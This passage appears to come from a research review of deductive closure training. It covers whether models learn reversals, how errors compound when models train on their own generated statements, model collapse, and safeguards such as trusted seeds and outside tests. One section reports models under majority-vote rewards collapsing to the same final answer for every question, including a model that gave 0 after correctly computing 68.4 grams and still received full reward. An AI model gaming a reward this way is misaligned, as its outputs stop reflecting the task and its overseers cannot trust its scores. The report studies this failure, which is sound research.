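Transformers learned to reverse facts from examples in one clear case. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, gave each entity its own single symbol instead of a name of several tokens. Their models trained on every fact in both directions for one group of entities, and on each fact in only one direction for another. On the missing directions, the models had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98. (This measure is 1 if the correct answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.) Even models with a single layer did well. When the researchers gave the entities two-token names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

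This result may not contradict the symmetry argument above, because the set-ups differ. In the simplified model of Ma and colleagues, nothing links Alice as part of a question to Alice as an answer, and the identity bridge works by adding that link. In Wang and Sun's experiment, each entity appears to have had one learned representation for both roles. The entities also took part in several facts, in randomly chosen directions, so most were the correct answer to something during training.

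Wang and Sun argue that ordinary language models don't learn to reverse facts because they don't connect how they represent a name when processing it with how they represent it when about to produce it. A model redesigned to predict whole concepts instead of tokens did learn to reverse facts about entities with two-token names. So written reversals can in principle teach a model the rule, but the models people would use with DCT don't seem to learn it from them.

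Inverting a relation may also be a separate skill from changing the order of the names. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on invented families. For some families, the training data included both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For others, it included only the first statement, and the researchers asked the models who the son of A is. This question requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in their original order, and the best models answered over 95% of these questions correctly. Accuracy was far lower when the question gave B and asked for A. It was just as low for symmetric relations such as "friend", which don't need inverting, so the order of the names must be the main obstacle.

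The 95% may overstate what the models understood, because a model that ignored the relation and gave whichever name usually followed A would often have been right. Still, it suggests that a model could learn from DCT that fathers have sons and apply this to new families, provided the question starts with the father.

Learning also carries over when the model already knows what connects the new fact to the old ones. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught models made-up facts that secretly depended on real ones. For example, every place in Europe had a crab as its emblem, and every place in Asia had a zebra. A model trained on Paris and the crab might then give the crab for Munich, though it had seen no emblem for Munich. Across 70 relations and eleven models, this worked best when a linear classifier could read the real fact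 (in this example, the continent) from the model's representation of the place before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92.

These were statistical generalisations, not deductions, but they help explain the difference. Munich's representation already contains something about Europe, so the model only has to attach a new label to that information. A strict reversal has no such information to use, because training on "Daphne Barrington is the director" doesn't put her name into the representation of the director.

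### From one kind of implication to another

If DCT taught a general habit of drawing conclusions, training on written reversals should also help with syllogisms, and vice versa. No one seems to have published a test of this. In Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment, the second set of facts had new types of property, but its test questions required the same kinds of inference as those for the first set.

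Two other studies come close to testing this. *Entailed Between the Lines* reports that models which learned to recognise implied meanings in descriptions of situations could also do so in conversations, and vice versa. But these models were given the relevant text, so they didn't need to recall a newly learned fact. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), training a question-answering model to respect a supplied set of implications also made it more consistent on facts outside the training set, though the rules were of the same kind as in training.

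This would be fairly easy to test directly with existing data. Researchers could augment one set of invented facts with reversals only, leave a second set as it is, and ask for syllogisms about both. Since written reversals haven't been enough to produce other reversals in ordinary language models, it would be surprising if they produced syllogisms.

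## Whether the model's errors compound

Training on written inferences seems to teach a model what they state and little else. This limits the benefit of deductive closure training, but it should also limit the harm, since one false implication among thousands should not affect most of what the model knows. Errors could still compound if the model later reasons from the false statement, or if training on it makes the model worse at judging the next batch.

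### How errors enter

A false seed, an invalid inference, a false background fact or a wrong judgement of truth can each introduce errors into the training data. DCT's steps protect against some of these better than others.

| Source of the error | Example | Step that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False seed | Stephen Hawking was born in Russia | Consistency evaluation, unless DCT fixes the seed as true |
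| Invalid inference | Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, so he was born in Finland | Double-check |
| False background fact | Ann is from Australia, so the capital of her home country is Sydney | None reliably |
| Wrong truth judgement | The model rates a false statement as probably true | Consistency evaluation, if the statement conflicts with other beliefs |

False background facts are hard to handle because the reasoning that uses them is valid. If the model takes Sydney for the capital of Australia, its conclusion about Ann still follows. A strict double-check would reject that conclusion, but it would also reject the correct version with Canberra. DCT doesn't label the background fact separately, so if the seed is open to doubt, an improbable conclusion counts against the seed instead. Such cases may be fairly common, since the model often drew on its own knowledge when it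 wrote implications of inserted facts.

The same model writes the statements and judges them, so it tends to miss its own mistakes. Suppose 80% of the statements it writes are true and it accepts 90% of the true ones. If it accepts 20% of the false ones, about 95% of the accepted statements will be true. But if the misconceptions that produced the false statements also lead it to accept 80% of them, only about 82% will be true, barely more than without the check.

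In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they had a model write its own questions and solve them. They decided against having the model supply an answer key, because it used the same weights in both roles and was "equally susceptible to error" in each. For programming, the model wrote tests for the code instead, since testing a program is often easier than writing one. For arithmetic and algebra, where checking is about as hard as solving, they rewarded the model for giving its most common answer.

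By this reasoning, DCT's double-check is more likely to catch invalid inferences than false facts. A model can work out that a fruit need not be an apple even if it first wrote the opposite. But if it wrote that Sydney is the capital of Australia, checking that claim relies on the same memory that produced the mistake.

A model can still improve with a shared judge. Chen and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model went from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. However, rewarding only the format of the answers raised the linear equations score to 55%, so most of the gain there may have had little to do with judging correctness.

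### One round and many

Akyürek and colleagues generated a single layer of implications and trained on them once, so their experiments did not measure compounding, which requires the output of one step to become the input of another. Performance on CREAK dropped after training on unchecked implications, which shows that bad inferences do damage within one round. The researchers also concede that DCT "may inadvertently perpetuate hallucinations" in some domains without their tests detecting it.

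One round of training can still make later errors more likely. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that training models to reason made them memorise false statements they generated in the process. Recall of the hallucinations that training reinforced rose by 4.83% on average, with the strongest effect on the hardest questions. The models memorised false statements even when they later retracted them, and became less likely to decline to answer. That training reinforced whole chains of reasoning, whereas DCT filters separate statements before training on them. But the finding about retractions may matter for DCT's fact-checking examples, which present a false claim followed by the word "False". If the training loss covers the whole example, training also teaches the model to write the claim.

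The formula for the consistency evaluation suggests how a memorised falsehood could survive a second round. For a seed with probability $s$ above 0.5, a single implication with probability $a$ overturns the seed only if

$$\frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{a}{1-a} < 1, \quad\text{that is, if } a < 1 - s.$$

Suppose the model gives a false seed a probability of 0.7. An implication that the model rates below 0.3 would expose the error. If a round of training raises the seed's probability to 0.95, the implication has to be rated below 0.05 to expose it. Training also raises the probability of the implications that DCT approved along with the seed, so the evidence against the seed gets weaker when it needs to be stronger.

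Repeated training could also reduce errors. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a method that repeats generation, checking and training over several rounds, with a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. As the student improves, so does the teacher, which then writes better problems and lets fewer incorrect samples through. The paper argues that, because of the averaging, only improvements that persist across batches reach the teacher. But a misconception can also persist across batches, and averaging would not remove it.

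Repeated self-correction without training is a small test of the judge alone. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), Llama 3.1-8B revised its answers several times with no outside check. Its overall score fell from 53.8 after two rounds to 50.9 after five. GPT-3.5's score fell from 52.2 to 50.4, then rose to 51.6. The paper attributes such declines to accumulated verification errors. The declines were modest, but the extra rounds did not improve either model's score.

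### A model of longer chains

If 82% of inferences are valid, as in the sample after the double-check, and errors are independent, the probability that all $k$ steps in a chain are valid is $0.82^k$.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains valid throughout | 82% | 67% | 55% | 45% | 37% |

The 82% comes from only 33 statements, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 91%. The chance that all three steps in a chain are correct could therefore be between 28% and 76%. Without the double-check, the sample's accuracy was 74%, which would make that chance 41%. For inserted facts, between 69% and 78% of the implications were at least plausible, so three plausible steps in a row would happen 33% to 47% of the time.

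The true figure would be higher if errors clustered around certain seeds. In the extreme case, 82% of seeds would lead only to valid inferences and the rest only to invalid ones, so 82% of chains would be valid at any length. Some clustering seems likely, because a model should reason more reliably about Germany's chancellors than about Finnish baseball.

A broken chain can also end in a true statement. "Hawking was born in Russia" is false, but it implies that he was born somewhere. Let $t_k$ be the probability that the statement at step $k$ is true, $v$ the chance that a true statement leads to another true one, and $r$ the chance that a false statement leads to a true one. Then

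$$t_{k+1} = v\,t_k + r\,(1 - t_k).$$

With $v = 0.82$ and, for illustration, $r = 0.3$, the share of true statements falls from 82% to 73% to 68% and levels off at $r/(1-v+r)$, or 62.5%. In this version, errors accumulate only up to a point.

The figure would be lower if the model reasoned less well from strange premises, because each error makes the next premise stranger. Deeper layers also contain more statements. If every statement yields three implications, a seed produces 3 in the first layer, 9 in the second and 27 in the third. Most of the 39 statements are in the deepest layer, so only 60% of them rest on a valid chain of inferences. One bad inference in the first layer means that the 12 statements derived from it don't have a valid chain.

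A valid chain guarantees a true conclusion only if the seed and all the background facts are true, and the 82% figure doesn't measure whether they are.

### Text written from a source

The best figures for the accuracy of generated factual text come from methods that give the model a source document to write from. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes EntiGraph, which has a model list the people, places and ideas in a document and then discuss how they are related. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 455 million tokens this way from 265 articles and books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Training Llama 3 8B on this text raised its accuracy on questions about the articles, asked without the articles in the prompt, from 39.5% to 56.2%.

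Researchers on the project read 150 random sentences from the generated text. They judged 53.2% to be subjective, such as interpretations of a character's motives. Of the remaining 70 or so, the articles supported 94.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.9% to 98.6%. If every step of a chain were this reliable, 84% of three-step chains would have no unsupported steps.

If the sample is representative, roughly 2.6% of the sentences in the corpus make an unsupported claim. That comes to about 12 million of its 455 million tokens, or nine times the length of the original articles. These claims seem to have done little damage. Once the model had also been trained to follow instructions, Yang had it summarise the articles from memory. When asked for longer summaries, it made many more relevant claims and only slightly more false ones, probably because the corpus repeated the supported claims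 in many forms while the unsupported ones were scattered.

These results carry over only partly to DCT. The hand check measured whether the article supported the generated text, and DCT's implications often go beyond any text in the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo was also a much stronger writer than Llama-2-7B. When Yang replaced it with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy still rose steadily with the amount of generated text, but from a lower level. This suggests that a model can learn usefully from text written by a model of about its own ability. However, the hand check did not cover Llama 3.1 8B's text, so more errors in that text could partly explain the lower scores.

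Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, more directly compared training a model on its own writing with training it on another model's. They wanted a small model to answer customers' questions about a Samsung television from its manual. Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o each wrote two questions with answers for each of 208 sections of the manual, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3-8B on each set. Three annotators then checked 100 answers from each model for hallucinations, meaning information absent from the manual. The researchers also used an automatic measure on 50 of the questions, which splits answers into single claims and checks them against the manual.

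| Model | Claims that the manual supports | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no further training | 90.8% | 13 of 100 |
| Trained on GPT-4o's answers | 91.2% | 9 of 100 |
| Trained on its own answers | 92.1% | 7 of 100 |
| Trained on its own answers and 100 refusals | 94.6% | 6 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 9 of 100 |

The differences in hallucinations are too small to rank the models. On a larger set of questions written by people, GPT-4o's answers did slightly better (89.6% to 88.8%), but that difference was not significant either. A model's own answers therefore seem to have been about as good to train on as those of a much stronger model.

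Lewis and colleagues suspect that a model learns better from familiar text, which could make up for the text's lower quality. To test this, they made two mixtures, each with equal numbers of examples from both writers. One used examples that were relatively predictable to Llama-3-8B, and the other used less predictable ones. Training on the predictable mixture gave 91.0% supported claims, significantly more than the 88.3% from the other. This is encouraging for DCT, because the model writes its own training text and so is already familiar with it. But the model's misconceptions are familiar to it too, so this advantage can't be relied on where the model is wrong.

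The resemblance to DCT is limited in other ways. The model had the relevant section of the manual in its prompt during both training and testing, so it learned to answer from a text rather than to store facts. It trained for one round. Most importantly, GPT-4o had corrected both sets of answers beforehand.

### Training each model on the last one's text

Experiments that do repeat the cycle have mostly used unfiltered text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model write a continuation of each, producing a new dataset of the same size. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote another, and so on. Later models did worse on real articles and produced text that the first model would almost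 never have written. The researchers call this model collapse.

They trace it to three sources of error that build up over the generations: finite samples, models that can't represent the true distribution, and imperfect training. With finite samples, for example, a fact that appears in one sentence in 1,000 will be missing from a sample of 1,000 sentences with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A model trained only on that sample could not pass the fact on to the next, so rare facts disappear first.

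Keeping a random 10% of the original data in every round reduced the damage to what the researchers call "only minor degradation". In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept all the data. They trained sequences of small models, each from scratch, on children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. The table shows the loss for a nine-million-parameter model, where lower is better.

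| Training data after the first model | First model | Fourth model | Tenth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stories and all generated ones | 1.82 | 1.74 | not reported |
| Newly generated stories only, in growing numbers | 1.82 | 2.18 | not reported |
| Newly generated stories only, in constant numbers | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |

The slight improvement in the top row may be due to longer training, since the dataset grew each time. The middle row shows that quantity alone doesn't prevent the decline. Replacing the data did far more harm when the models generated text more conservatively, at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1. The tenth model's loss then reached 9.85. DCT samples implications at 0.6, so repeated rounds would probably favour the model's most typical statements.

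Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear regression. Each model fits $T$ data points per round with $d$ input features, and every round adds fresh random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected errors of the $n$th model are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2}.$$

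If each round's data replaces the earlier data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates instead, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the first model's error, because the noise from round $i$ affects only a fraction $1/i$ of the data, and squaring makes its contribution $1/i^2$.

This bound depends on the noise being independent from round to round, which a model's misconceptions need not be. The paper doesn't treat shared errors, but the result for them follows from its formula for the fitted weights, in which the error from round $i$ enters with weight $1/i$. If every model after the first adds the same error $b$, the total under accumulation is

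$$b\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right).$$

The drift comes to about $1.9b$ for the tenth model and $4.2b$ for the hundredth, compared with $9b$ and $99b$ when the original data is replaced. Keeping the original data slows the drift a great deal, but it still grows without limit. A misconception might grow like this if it makes the model write further falsehoods of the same kind, but it would not if it merely persists.

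Generated data can still do harm when it is added to the real data rather than replacing it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points to results in which a model trained on both ended up worse than one trained on the real data alone.

These studies show the risk of losing the original data, but they are less useful for predicting whether errors will compound in DCT. None of them filtered the generated text for truth, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not whether their statements were correct. A model could keep a low loss on Wikipedia while learning that Billups was born in Finland. DCT also keeps its source in the training data, except in the unsupervised version, which has no original text.

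### Training on majority answers

Self-training on majority answers is closer to DCT because the model selects what it learns. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. After each update, the updated model's most common answers became the next labels.

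At first, this roughly doubled accuracy on three competition tests that were not part of the training. With two of the three training sets, the model's peak accuracy matched that of a model trained on correct answers. On DAPO, the largest set, with 17,398 problems, the model reached about 75% of the improved model's final performance, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Near the end, it wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

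The collapsed model's strategy was the best possible under the reward, since identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller Qwen model. Asked how much sugar a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and it received full reward both times.

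Majority rewards can also entrench an ordinary mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that they drive the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia 40% of the time, Canberra 35% and other cities 25%. With enough samples, Sydney wins the vote, and training removes Canberra, the correct answer, even though it was nearly as common. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement among a model's answers rose significantly faster when it was trained on majority labels than on correct ones, with no matching gain in accuracy.

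The collapse may not carry over to training on factual statements, because DCT's statements don't have the boxed answer that mathematics problems require. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models that had collapsed on mathematics performed about as well as before on programming and general knowledge. It suggests that the models had learned to put the same answer in the box every time, while their reasoning stayed mostly intact.

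A model trained with DCT could avoid contradicting itself by labeling every statement false, because DCT's constraint is always satisfied when the seed is false. After one unsupervised round on CREAK, the model answered "true" less often than before. Training balances true and false examples, which should counteract this, but checking whether it does would require several rounds.

Shafayat and colleagues also tried fixing the labels in advance, using the original model's majority answers. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable. A single round of DCT resembles this variant because the model finishes judging before training starts. Later rounds could keep the original model as the judge, so that training would not make its judgments worse. However, it would still make its original mistakes, and it would judge newly inserted facts poorly because it never learned them.

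### Safeguards and their cost in labels

| Safeguard | Main protection | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted seeds | Keeps false premises out | One judgement per seed, or none if a reliable reference work exists |
| Retained source text | Slows the loss of original knowledge | None |
| Independent checker | Catches errors that it doesn't share with the writer | A sample to test the checker |
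| Tests against outside facts | Show when to stop | A fixed test set, and samples of new statements |

Trusted seeds are efficient because one judgement about a seed bears on everything the model derives from it. They matter more as chains get longer, since a false seed undermines every later inference that depends on it. They don't guard against invalid inferences or false background facts.

Retaining the source takes only storage and computation, though there is little to retain when the source is a single inserted sentence. It is worth keeping both in the training data, as in the experiments on collapse, and in the prompt while the model writes, as in EntiGraph. Keeping it in the prompt probably does more for accuracy, because the model can then rely less on memory.

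An independent checker needs no labels for the training data, but someone has to make sure that it works. Lewis and colleagues had different checkers correct Llama-3-8B's answers to questions written by people, then trained a model on each version. The manual supported 88.0% of the claims from the model trained on uncorrected answers, and 89.7% when GPT-4o was the checker. With Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from the same family as Llama-3-8B, the figure was 82.0%, lower than with no checking. The test had only 50 questions, but the result is a good reason to check about a hundred corrections by hand before using a checker on thousands. Using a stronger model from elsewhere also means that the first model is no longer improving by itself.

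More elaborate voting does not replace an outside check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a method that monitors whether correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. The survey notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers, which provide "no independent guarantee of correctness".

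A small test against outside facts can detect a dramatic failure. Shafayat and colleagues found that 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, was enough to stop training near its peak. With accuracy around 50%, a test of that size has a standard error of almost four percentage points, so it would reveal a collapse but not a loss of one point per round.

False facts are harder to detect than a collapse in mathematics, which affects nearly every question. A false belief about Australia's capital shows up only in questions about Australia, and a fixed test may not contain any. To catch such errors, people would have to check a fresh sample of the statements the model is about to learn. At 150 statements per round, the size of the EntiGraph check, ten rounds would take 1,500 judgements. That is far fewer than labelling everything would take, but the method would no longer be entirely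 label-free.
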